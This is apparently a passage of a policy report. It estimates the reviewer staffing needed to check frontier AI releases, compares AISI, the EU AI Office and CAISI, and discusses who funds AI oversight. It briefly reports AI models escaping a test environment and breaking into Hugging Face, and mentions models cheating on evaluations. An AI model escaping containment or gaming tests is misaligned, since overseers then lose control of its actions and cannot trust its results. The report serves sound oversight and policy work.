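The staffing formula for drug reviews also works for AI models, with the number of submissions equal to the number of developers times the number of major releases each one makes.

The low case has five developers, because Christoph names five that have signed the EU's code. The high case has ten, to allow for Meta and other companies that train very large models.

The estimate counts models that a company releases together as one release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, covers three models. Astra followed eight weeks later, and by the end of September OpenAI had added two smaller models and a new agent product to Astra's card. The low case assumes two major releases a year for each developer, and the high case assumes four.

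**Risk areas.** The low case covers the three risk areas that OpenAI's framework tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The high case covers five: AI that improves itself, plus the four risks that the EU's code names, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

**Hours.** These come from the table of checks, and each reviewer has 1,600 productive hours a year, as in the drug estimate.

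| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 10 |
| Major releases per developer per year | 2 | 4 |
| Releases to review per year | 10 | 40 |
| Risk areas per release | 3 | 5 |
| Hours per risk area, for the first five checks | 320 | 1,560 |
| Hours to judge the conclusion | 80 | 400 |
| Total hours per release | 1,040 | 8,200 |
| Total hours per year | 10,400 | 328,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 6.5 | 205 |

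The high case comes close to the 7,849 hours that the FDA records for a novel drug application, and the low case is about 13% of that. The FDA's figure is only a rough guide to what is plausible, because AI reviewers have no factories to inspect and no ten-year safety record to study, but they do have to run experiments.

The table omits some necessary work. A body with duties like New York's would also read 20 to 40 quarterly summaries a year. At 20 hours each in the low case and 80 in the high case, it would need at most two more people, largely because a summary contains so little that a reviewer can check.

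Replacing old tests takes longer. OpenAI retired several tests when it released Astra, some because they were no longer hard enough to tell strong models apart. If the body builds one new test a year in each of three risk areas, at 500 hours per test, it needs about one more person. If it builds three a year in each of five areas, at 2,000 hours per test, it needs 19 more. Adding these tasks and 42 support staff for every 100 reviewers, the FDA's ratio, brings the total to about 11 people in the low case and 320 in the high case.

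### What drives the difference

Each row below changes one assumption in the low case of 6.5 reviewers.

| Change | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| Five risk areas instead of three | 10.5 |
| Ten developers instead of five | 13 |
| Four releases a year instead of two | 13 |
| The high number of hours for every check | 32 |

The cost depends much more on the depth of the checks than on which companies governments cover. In the low case, a reviewer reads 80 transcripts and reruns a few tests. That would probably catch a fault that affects many runs, such as frequent cheating, but it could easily miss a fault like the clue in OpenAI's protein test.

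A body could save staff by reviewing some releases more thoroughly than others. If, in the high case, each developer's most capable model got the full 8,200 hours once a year and the other 30 releases got the low number of hours in all five risk areas, the body would need 83 reviewers instead of 205. But the developer is usually the first to decide whether a release is a minor update, so the body would need to run a few quick tests of its own before accepting that label.

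A staff sized for the annual average would also be too small in the busiest weeks. A reviewer has about 130 productive hours in 30 days, so completing even one low-case review in that time takes eight people, more than the 6.5 that the formula gives for the whole year. If two developers release models in the same month, the reviews take 16 people. A three-day window like Apollo's would require 43 people, and some tests would still not finish in time. The reviewing body can reduce these peaks by getting access to earlier versions of a model, but it then has to check that the final version behaves in the same way.

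The formula leaves out the cost of computing. If the body used 200,000 GPU-hours at the assumed $2 an hour on every release, it would spend $4 million a year in the low case and $16 million in the high case. It could ask developers to provide the computing power, which would save public money but let the company under review control how many tests the reviewers could run.

Most of these hours are guesses, and a new body could replace them with measurements within a year by having its reviewers record their time for each check and each risk area. Reviewers should also record which checks they skipped and why, to avoid the circularity in the FDA's time-sheet forecasts.

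## Comparing the AI testing bodies with the work they face

Checking every major AI release would take about 11 people for light checks and about 320 for thorough ones. Three public bodies now do some of this work. AISI, in Britain, has the most technical staff but no legal powers. The European AI Office has strong powers and a safety unit of about 38 people. CAISI, in the United States, where most frontier developers are based, has $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its results.

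### AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. It can't make a developer hand over a model, so it depends on companies wanting its help or its goodwill.

Its budget is about £66 million a year, and the government gave it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The £240 million probably covers several years, since it would last more than three and a half years at the yearly rate. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years it would cover. Spread over three years, it would raise the budget to about £106 million a year.

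In August 2025 AISI had around 250 employees, including about 90 technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The count is more than a year old, so AISI may have grown since. The technical staff matter most for testing, because the others presumably work on things like policy, grants and administration.

The British government set AISI up to avoid the usual obstacles to hiring specialists. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical jobs. Ian Hogarth, its chair, compares it to "great startups within government" because it escaped much of the bureaucracy other departments face. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

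Hiring from the companies has the same drawback at AISI as at the FDA. An AISI engineer's most likely next employer is a company whose models they have tested, and nobody has published a study of whether this affects their findings. Ministers can also end AISI's exemptions whenever they choose.

AISI's output is easier to see than that of the other two bodies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is fair evidence that AISI finds real problems but weaker evidence that CAISI doesn't, because the developers choose what goes into these documents and CAISI may report its findings privately to other agencies.

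AISI also publishes its own research. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, have about the same cyber abilities as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so governments can use this gap to estimate how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a new cyber ability out of general use. Another AISI study, on how AI models persuade people, appeared in *Science*.

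AISI gets its influence from its connections to people who have powers it lacks. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This seems to work well, but it depends on who holds these jobs. A future prime minister could choose an adviser who doesn't trust AISI, and companies could then safely ignore it.

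### The AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to test models, demand documents from developers and order them to fix problems. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

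Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for ignoring a request for information, 1% or €7.5 million. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, gives the full 3%, which matches Article 101 of the AI Act. The difference matters because a small office relies on companies to answer its requests.

#### How many people do the work

Published counts of the people who supervise the most capable models range from about 35 to more than 40. The most detailed count comes from a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). In late July, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

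The other counts are close to this:

- In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them technical, as reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.
- On 28 July Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a figure of 36 for the evaluation unit.
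- Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement.
- In late September the *New York Times* put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

These are probably counts of the same unit on different days, with or without vacancies and support staff, though Touzet may have meant the compliance team. A difference of five people barely affects the comparison, but including the compliance team does, because the two teams together have 72 people.

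The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, separate from the 38 people already in the safety unit. According to Soares, the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although the Associated Press wrote on 31 July that the office was expanding by 38 people.

The office has missed staffing plans before. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to at least 160. Seven months after that deadline it had 145. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the office was also planning for 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox (a scheme for trying out products under supervision).

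Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Christoph. The comparable figure is the 72 people in the safety and compliance teams, since the other four teams have different jobs. If all 38 new posts went to those two teams, they would have 110 people, still 50 short. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in the European Business Review for over 200 people in the two teams by the end of 2025, the same size as the team the Commission had promised for enforcing its rules on online platforms.

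#### Why the office finds it hard to hire

Transformer found that the office's 2025 job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. This is good pay for an academic, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Rigid EU pay scales leave managers little room to raise an offer.

Money is only part of the problem. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission faces informal pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says that Europe has few experts of this kind and that many prefer to work in the United States, London or Paris. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The FDA had much the same problem, although it was hiring from a much larger pool.

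The job of lead scientific adviser took especially long to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. The European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 20 months after the closing date (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The office has recruited strong researchers, including some from Oxford, Google and AISI. It can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and appoint panel members to evaluate a model. This could help when several models arrive at once, but the experts presumably have other jobs and may not be free when needed. Someone would also need to check their links to the developers.

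#### The first requests for information

The office first used its powers in August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to model developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday, though the office may have sent the requests in two batches.

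One kind of request covered model safety and security, independent evaluations, and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission hasn't said who received it, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other kind was for a detailed summary of training data and an account of how the company complies with copyright law. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published such a summary and had not joined informal talks with the office.

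At least 30 of the office's first letters were about training data, and many of the recipients were probably not frontier developers. The law requires the office to do this work, but its compliance team has limited time. Touzet thinks the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

Sending requests within a month is a reasonable start. The Commission also opened cases within months of its rules on large online platforms taking effect in 2023, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A lack of fines by the end of 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that the AI Office is weak.

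A gap in the law may be more serious than the shortage of staff. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act, according to the *New York Times* article that Uuk summarises.

The office also faces political pressure, but from a foreign government. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Large fines for American AI developers would probably get a similar response, and the Commission, which decides on those fines, also negotiates trade with the United States.

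### CAISSI

The Biden administration set up CAISI in the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, as the US AI Safety Institute. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Comparisons of CAISSI's funding with AISI's differ depending on whether they count a loan. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, split over two years, which brings CAISSI's total to about $15 million, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much. At $1.35 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, which is 8.9 times $10 million and 5.9 times $15 million, so both comparisons are roughly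 right.

AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. If AISI still has about 250 people, CAISSI has fewer than 84, and its budget suggests far fewer. AISI spends about $356,000 per employee, about the same as the FDA's drug programme spends per full-time equivalent. At that rate, CAISSI's yearly budget would cover 28 people, or 42 with the loan.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that people with the skills to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to CAISSI for "tours of duty", or temporary government service. This could bring in people who would never take a permanent government job, but it would also mean constantly training new staff and having more staff who expect to return to industry.

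Even so, CAISI has a good technical reputation. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. It has completed at least 40 evaluations of AI models. Forty evaluations at 1,040 hours each, the low estimate for one release, would take 26 person-years, which is feasible for a staff of a few dozen over two or three years. But the total doesn't measure how thorough the evaluations were, and some may have been brief tests of a single ability.

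#### Political control of CAISSI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISSI, and the White House had him removed four days later. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISSI's acting director.

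In May the department removed a description of CAISSI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press (AP) that by November the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

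The administration applied this pressure through its control over who ran CAISSI and what it could publish, not through the centre's budget, which stayed at $10 million. An agency that takes no industry money can therefore still be unable to report what it finds.

The pressure could override the evidence either in a company's favour or against it. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. But an administration that dislikes one developer could exaggerate the faults in that company's models and play down those in its rivals' models.

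There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding. But the halt to its reports makes interference harder to detect, because outsiders can no longer compare CAISSI's results with those of AISI or the developers.

Some people see advantages in the new arrangement, because officials close to the president might get more attention and money for CAISSI, whose work was easy to ignore before. CAISSI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government used export controls to take the model offline, but Transformer found that the results apparently had little effect on the decision. White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders settled it by arguing among themselves. When the health secretary overruled the FDA on emergency contraception in 2011, she had to reject a decision that the agency was ready to make. Nobody had to overrule CAISSI, because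 it had no formal role in the decision on Anthropic's models.

Closeness to political leaders doesn't have to harm a testing body. Leung advises the British prime minister, and AISI still publishes findings that embarrass developers and sometimes AISI itself. The White House could reduce the critics' concerns by appointing a permanent director and letting CAISSI publish again. Instead, it has created a Super Intelligence Force to lead on AI policy. Its members include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. The force has no legal authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that these appointments treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Some secrecy is reasonable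 when testing whether a model can help build a weapon, but that doesn't explain withholding every assessment.

### The three bodies side by side

| | AISI | AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About £66 million ($89 million), with another £120 million announced | Unclear (an early figure of €46.5 million may cover more than one year) | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
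| Staff | About 250, of whom 90 technical (August 2025) | 145, of whom 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance (July 2026) | Fewer than a third of AISI's |
| Pay | Above normal civil service rates | About $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax (2025) | Well below private offers |
| Computing power | Amount unclear | Amount unclear | Amount unclear |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | Compulsory if documents are insufficient or the Scientific Panel raises an alert | By agreement with developers |
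| Legal powers | None | Can demand information, order changes, restrict or withdraw models, and have the Commission impose fines | None over developers |
| What it publishes | Research and some test results, with others in developers' own documents | Guidance and notices, but not the names of companies it questions | No model assessments since June 2026 |

Computing power is the hardest thing to compare, though it limits how much a body can test. About $400,000 of computing would be enough for a jailbreak search as large as one part of OpenAI's own. If CAISSI spent that much on each of ten releases a year, the total would be $4 million, or 40% of its regular budget. The same spending would take less than 5% of AISI's budget. CAISSI therefore has much more reason to accept computing power from developers.

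### How far the staff would stretch

The estimate of 11 people for light checks includes support staff. About eight would do the technical work, which includes replacing old tests and reading developers' quarterly summaries. Thorough checks on 40 releases a year would take about 226 technical staff. A mixed approach, with a thorough review of each developer's best model once a year and light reviews of all other releases, would take about 104.

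| Approach | Technical staff needed | AISI (90) | AI Office safety unit (38) | CAISSI (42, if its budget and loan paid only for staff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light checks on 10 releases | 8 | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Mixed approach | 104 | 87% of the need | 37% | 40% |
| Thorough checks on 40 releases | 226 | 40% | 17% | 19% |

These percentages overstate the capacity of all three bodies. AISI's technical staff also do research unconnected with any release, such as studying persuasion. Some of the AI Office's safety staff are presumably lawyers and administrators, and the figure for CAISI does not allow for computing costs.

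All three bodies could manage light checks, though CAISSI only barely. Eleven people would cost about $3.9 million at the FDA's rate and computing would cost another $4 million, which together is about four-fifths of CAISSI's $10 million. Thorough checks on every release would cost about $130 million a year, more than AISI has. Jay Obernolte, the congressman who sponsored a bill to give CAISSI a legal basis, guessed that CAISSI would eventually need closer to $100 million.

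The yearly figures also don't reflect the rush before a release. In 30 days, AISI's 90 technical staff have about 11,700 productive hours, enough for one thorough 8,200-hour review but not two. The AI Office's safety unit has about 4,900 hours, so it couldn't finish one even if its staff did nothing else.

The AI Office's main job, however, is to read the reports that developers send it, which takes much less time than rerunning their tests. On the same assumptions about hours, checking only whether each test fits the risk and whether the conclusion follows would take 200 to 1,000 hours per release, which adds up to the work of one to 25 people a year. A unit of 38 could therefore read every report, even in the busiest case, and still have about 13 people to rerun tests on two or three models a year.

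This is close to the AI Act's intended approach, which puts documents before testing. But someone who only reads reports has to trust the developer's scores, and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a single score can leave out.

### Whether a small team of experts is enough

One argument for small teams is that perhaps five to ten developers matter most, and they do much of the testing themselves, so a public body only has to check their work. Skill may also matter more than numbers. If one person finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can usually confirm it quickly, even if the other 30 people on the team found nothing. CAISI has strong researchers on a tiny budget, and more money would not have made the White House listen to them.

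Small teams can also reuse their tests. The estimate assumes every review takes about the same number of hours, but a body that has already built a good cyber test needs far fewer hours to run it on the next model. It can save more time by focusing mostly on what has changed since the last release.

The opposing case is that a public body's silence may reassure people. One good tester can find a fault, but being confident that there are no serious faults requires broad testing. A body with eight technical staff and three risk areas has two or three people for each. If its only virologist leaves, it can't properly judge claims about biological weapons until it hires another, and all three bodies struggle to hire.

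The work is also getting harder because AI agents take many steps on their own, so testers can no longer judge them by their final answers alone. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that an agent asked to book a flight might appear to succeed but make a huge mistake along the way that only a record of every step would reveal. Reading those records is one of the slowest parts of a review.

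Official duties tend to grow faster than staff. A recent amendment to the AI Act gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI products that run on a model made by the same company and for AI built into the largest online platforms. The office may therefore need more people even if the number of frontier models stays the same.

AISI's experience is the best available evidence on whether a larger staff helps, and it is mixed. AISI has the largest technical staff of the three and finds problems that other agencies miss, which suggests that size helps. But it didn't finish some of its tests of OpenAI's Astra before release, at least partly because it was short of time. Doubling the staff can't fully make up for late access to a model.

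A few dozen good people seem to be enough to find some serious problems and warn a government about them, but they cannot certify that a model is safe. Governments that fund a small team should say this publicly, because a developer will be tempted to present a short test that found little as official approval.

AISI and CAISI could help settle how much team size matters. They have already agreed to share research and testing, so they could each test the same model separately, with the same access and number of days, and compare their findings. If CAISI missed little that AISI found, the case for small teams would be much stronger. But the administration would have to let CAISI share its results.

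## Deciding who pays for AI review

Taxpayers fund AISI, the AI Office and CAISI. New York will instead charge AI companies for the state office that oversees them, starting in January 2027. Other plans would have developers pay private auditors. Under each arrangement, someone can cut off the reviewers' money or their access to the models.

### New York's charge on large developers

Under section 1428 of the RAISE Act, published online as New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large frontier developers will "be assessed in pro rata shares by the department to defray the operating expenses" of administering the act, including indirect costs. The department is New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the act.

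DFS adds up the cost of administering the act and divides it pro rata among the companies. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act doesn't specify in proportion to what. DFS could use revenue, computing power or the number of models, or it could charge every company the same. The act lets the office write regulations, which could settle the question.

DFS already charges other industries for their own supervision. Under a general rule in state law, reproduced in CounselStack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, insurers pay the costs that come solely from regulating insurance. The fee for cryptocurrency companies is probably a closer precedent for AI review, because few of them hold a licence (25 in 2020, according to Blockworks' *NY Authorities To Collect More Fees From Crypto Companies*). Each licensed company pays an amount that rises with the value of its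 transactions and the assets it holds for customers, plus an equal share of the remaining cost, according to Mondaq.

The state does not seem to have published a budget for DIGIT or what any developer will pay. In late November, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* told companies to register by 1 January and prepare for the payments, but it gave no figure. The office is small. It hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, in September, according to Spangler's (2026) *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. More staff were due to join DFS employees already working on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. If DIGIT grew to 12 people and spent as much per employee as AISI, it would cost about $4.3 million a year.

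The developers' payments won't cover all of the reviewing. A new centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Of its $55 million, $30 million comes from donations led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state university system, according to Hoodline's *New York Unveils Nation's First Independent AI Research Center at SUNY Binghamton* (2026). The centre gives the state expertise that the developers don't pay for, but DIGIT may come to rely on it, and its donors could stop giving.

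A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share, but the financial penalties for not paying are much weaker than this ban. After a hearing, the office can levy an amount equal to what the company owes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* interprets this as recovery of the unpaid money. The separate penalty of $1,000 a day is for missing or false disclosure statements. A company that withheld payment might therefore owe little more than its original share, unless the state was willing to bar its models from New York. Interest and a penalty that grows with the delay would fix this.

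The federal government could also end the funding. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, warns that the RAISE Act may be a prime target for federal agencies, which President Trump has ordered to challenge state AI laws. If a court struck down only the charge, the rest of the act would survive, because it has a severability clause, according to New York State Senate records. DIGIT would then have the same duties but no money from developers. The legislature could guard against this by promising to cover the office's costs from general taxation if the charge fails.

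### One budget and five payers

Suppose an oversight body costs $10 million a year, the size of CAISI's appropriation, and five companies share the bill. Their yearly revenues are $400 billion, $200 billion, $50 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion. These revenues are invented, but they reflect an industry in which technology giants compete with much younger companies. The last column of the table adds a sixth company with revenue of $100 billion.

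| How the body divides the cost | Largest of five payers | Smallest of five payers | Largest of six payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $2.00 million (20%) | $2.00 million (20%) | $1.67 million (17%) |
| By revenue | $5.71 million (57%) | $0.14 million (1%) | $5.00 million (50%) |
| Half equally, half by revenue | $3.86 million (39%) | $1.07 million (11%) | $3.33 million (33%) |

Charging by revenue matches the fee to each company's ability to pay, but one company then supplies more than half of the money. Adding a sixth company doesn't reduce that share much. Equal shares reduce the dependence on any one company, and even the smallest company would pay only 0.02% of its revenue. A company might withhold its payment to win a concession, but none would do so to save money.

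Individual drug companies supply a much smaller share of fee revenue. A company with 100 approved products and five full-price applications in fiscal 2026 would have paid about $68 million, or 4.3% of the FDA's target revenue. To supply a fifth of the target through product fees alone, it would have needed about 700 products, a quarter of all those subject to the fee.

With ten weeks of spending in reserve, the FDA could replace the 4.3% lost if one payer stopped paying for more than four years. With the same reserve, the AI body could replace one payer's fees for just under a year if all payers had equal shares, but for only about four months if that payer's share was 57%. A body with few payers should therefore hold a reserve at least as large as its biggest payer's yearly share, which is 30 weeks of spending in the revenue-based example.

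The remaining companies could also make up the shortfall. New York's wording seems to allow this, since the developers together owe the office's costs. But if the largest company in the example left, the second largest company's revenue-based bill would rise from $2.9 million to $6.7 million, and it could reasonably object.

Companies that pay fees can act together even when there are many of them. Drug companies negotiate PDUFA through trade associations, so the industry isn't weak just because each company has little influence. In one respect New York's developers have less influence than drug companies, because the act doesn't give them regular negotiations over what the office does with their money.

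Few regulators have depended on as few companies as the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which Congress created in 1992 to supervise the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies paid its whole budget, but Congress had to approve the amount every year. In a 2006 report on accounting manipulation at Fannie Mae, the regulator found that executives had directed lobbyists to seek a cut in its appropriation until it replaced its director. The report gives only the regulator's side of a bitter dispute, but the tactic it describes would have worked without Fannie Mae withholding any payment. In 2008 Congress replaced the regulator with an agency that collects its assessments without a yearly vote.

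New York faces a version of this risk, because the state can spend the developers' money only if the legislature appropriates it. A law could let DIGIT spend up to a fixed cap without a yearly vote. Lawmakers would lose some control, so they would need another way to check the spending, such as an annual audit.

More payers would help too. A bill called RAISE Act 2.0 would also cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models in three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. That would include companies that spend heavily before they earn much, though the effect on the budget depends on whether they must pay the assessments.

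### Public money for CAISSI

Under public funding, developers pay nothing and the government is the testing body's only payer. Transformer describes two proposals in Congress that would raise CAISI's budget. The Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. They had not introduced it by July 2026, partly because most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state AI laws. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a narrower bill, would authorise $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule prevents a bill from exceeding a ceiling that the appropriations committee sets.

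Authorisation only gives Congress permission to spend. CAISI would receive the money only if Congress also appropriated it, so a $100 million authorisation could still leave the centre with $10 million.

At AISI's spending per employee, $20 million would pay for about 56 people and $100 million for about 280. If CAISI also had AISI's proportion of technical staff, about 100 of those 280 would be technical, close to the 104 needed for the mixed approach, which includes one thorough review of each developer a year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said the smaller bill would let CAISI do "a little bit more" of its present work.

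The smaller bill might still be valuable because it would write CAISSI's role into law. At present the administration can change the centre's duties without asking Congress. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move CAISSI out of the standards institute. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to a different department because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth.

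Congress can cut CAISI's funding, and the White House can halt its reports, as it did in June 2026. Multiyear appropriations would reduce the first risk. Reducing the second would require a legal duty to publish assessments, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. Neither change would guarantee CAISI access to models, which it gets by agreement. A developer could end its agreement after a critical report unless Congress made access compulsory.

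### Auditors whom developers pay

Private audits cost the government little, so they appeal to legislators who want more scrutiny without a large agency. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of developers' compliance from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require annual outside audits. The Great American AI Act would require each frontier developer to hire a private organisation, licensed by CAISSI, to audit its models. The developer wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

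The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor, internal controls, and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that President Trump described the arrangement as companies policing themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can leave.

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised. If a developer's framework sets a high threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, an auditor can confirm that the developer applied the threshold correctly without asking whether it was too high. Such audits are useful because a company may quietly ignore its own rules, but they do not replace the reviewer's check on whether a test fits the risk.

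The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely than those chosen by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

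The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Rechecking a pollution reading is also easier than rechecking a judgement about an AI model. But the results are strong evidence that auditors can remain private and work for a fee without being chosen by the companies they audit.

Credit ratings show a similar effect. Moody's began to charge companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's then rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Standard & Poor's switched to charging the companies in 1974, and its ratings rose to match. The timing makes the change in payer a likely cause, although this was not an experiment.

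Defenders of private auditing reply that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. This argument is strongest when the auditor has many clients. An audit firm that earned all its income equally from three frontier AI developers would lose a third of it if one left, and few other developers could replace that client.

A developer can cut off an auditor's fee and access by switching to another firm. It would be better for the regulator to assign the auditor for a fixed term of several years, collect the fee itself and pay a second firm to recheck a sample of the work. The auditor could leave early only after telling the regulator why. Developers would object that an assigned firm might lack the right skills or work for a rival, so they should be able to challenge an assignment if they give their reasons.

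### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedding evaluators could give them time and access that money can't buy. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, but an embedded evaluator could watch a model develop for months and see how staff use it before release.

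Under this arrangement, the company can end an evaluator's access or keep the evaluator out of a crucial meeting. A contract could require the company to give the government written reasons before ending anyone's access, and to let the evaluator report serious risks without the company's approval. A law would be safer, because the company can decline to renew a contract.

Working closely with a company can affect reviewers' judgement even when the company doesn't pay them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York long kept examiners on site at the largest banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim of Columbia University led a review of the New York Fed's supervision and found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed said that the staff's capture by the banks had been visible within three weeks. The review relied on interviews, so it can't show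 which decisions would have been different. Its findings are still a good reason to rotate embedded evaluators between companies and have someone outside check their conclusions.

### Evaluators who refuse the money

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. It therefore does not have the motive that the Gujarat auditors had. But companies have given it computing credits and free use of their models, and its most valuable evidence still depends on access that developers grant.

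Relying on a few donors can concentrate power as much as relying on a few companies. The charity Coefficient Giving has supported many AI safety organisations and is the main funder of Transformer, the publication that has done much of the reporting on CAISSI's difficulties. This doesn't make the reporting wrong, but outsiders should know that a critic, an evaluator and a news outlet may share a funder. Donors can also lose interest, and a non-profit that tests models every few weeks can't easily survive a gap between grants.

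An evaluator can limit its donors' power by publishing their names, capping the share of its funding that any one of them gives and keeping a year's costs in reserve, but only the law can guarantee it access to models. The RAISE Act requires developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, so New Yorkers will learn if a company stops inviting them, but it gives evaluators no right to test models. A legislature could accredit a few non-profits and require developers to give them the same model versions that private auditors get.

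Accreditation would give the government some influence over the evaluators, since it could remove a critic from the list. The accrediting body should therefore have to publish its reasons and allow an appeal.

### The European platform fee

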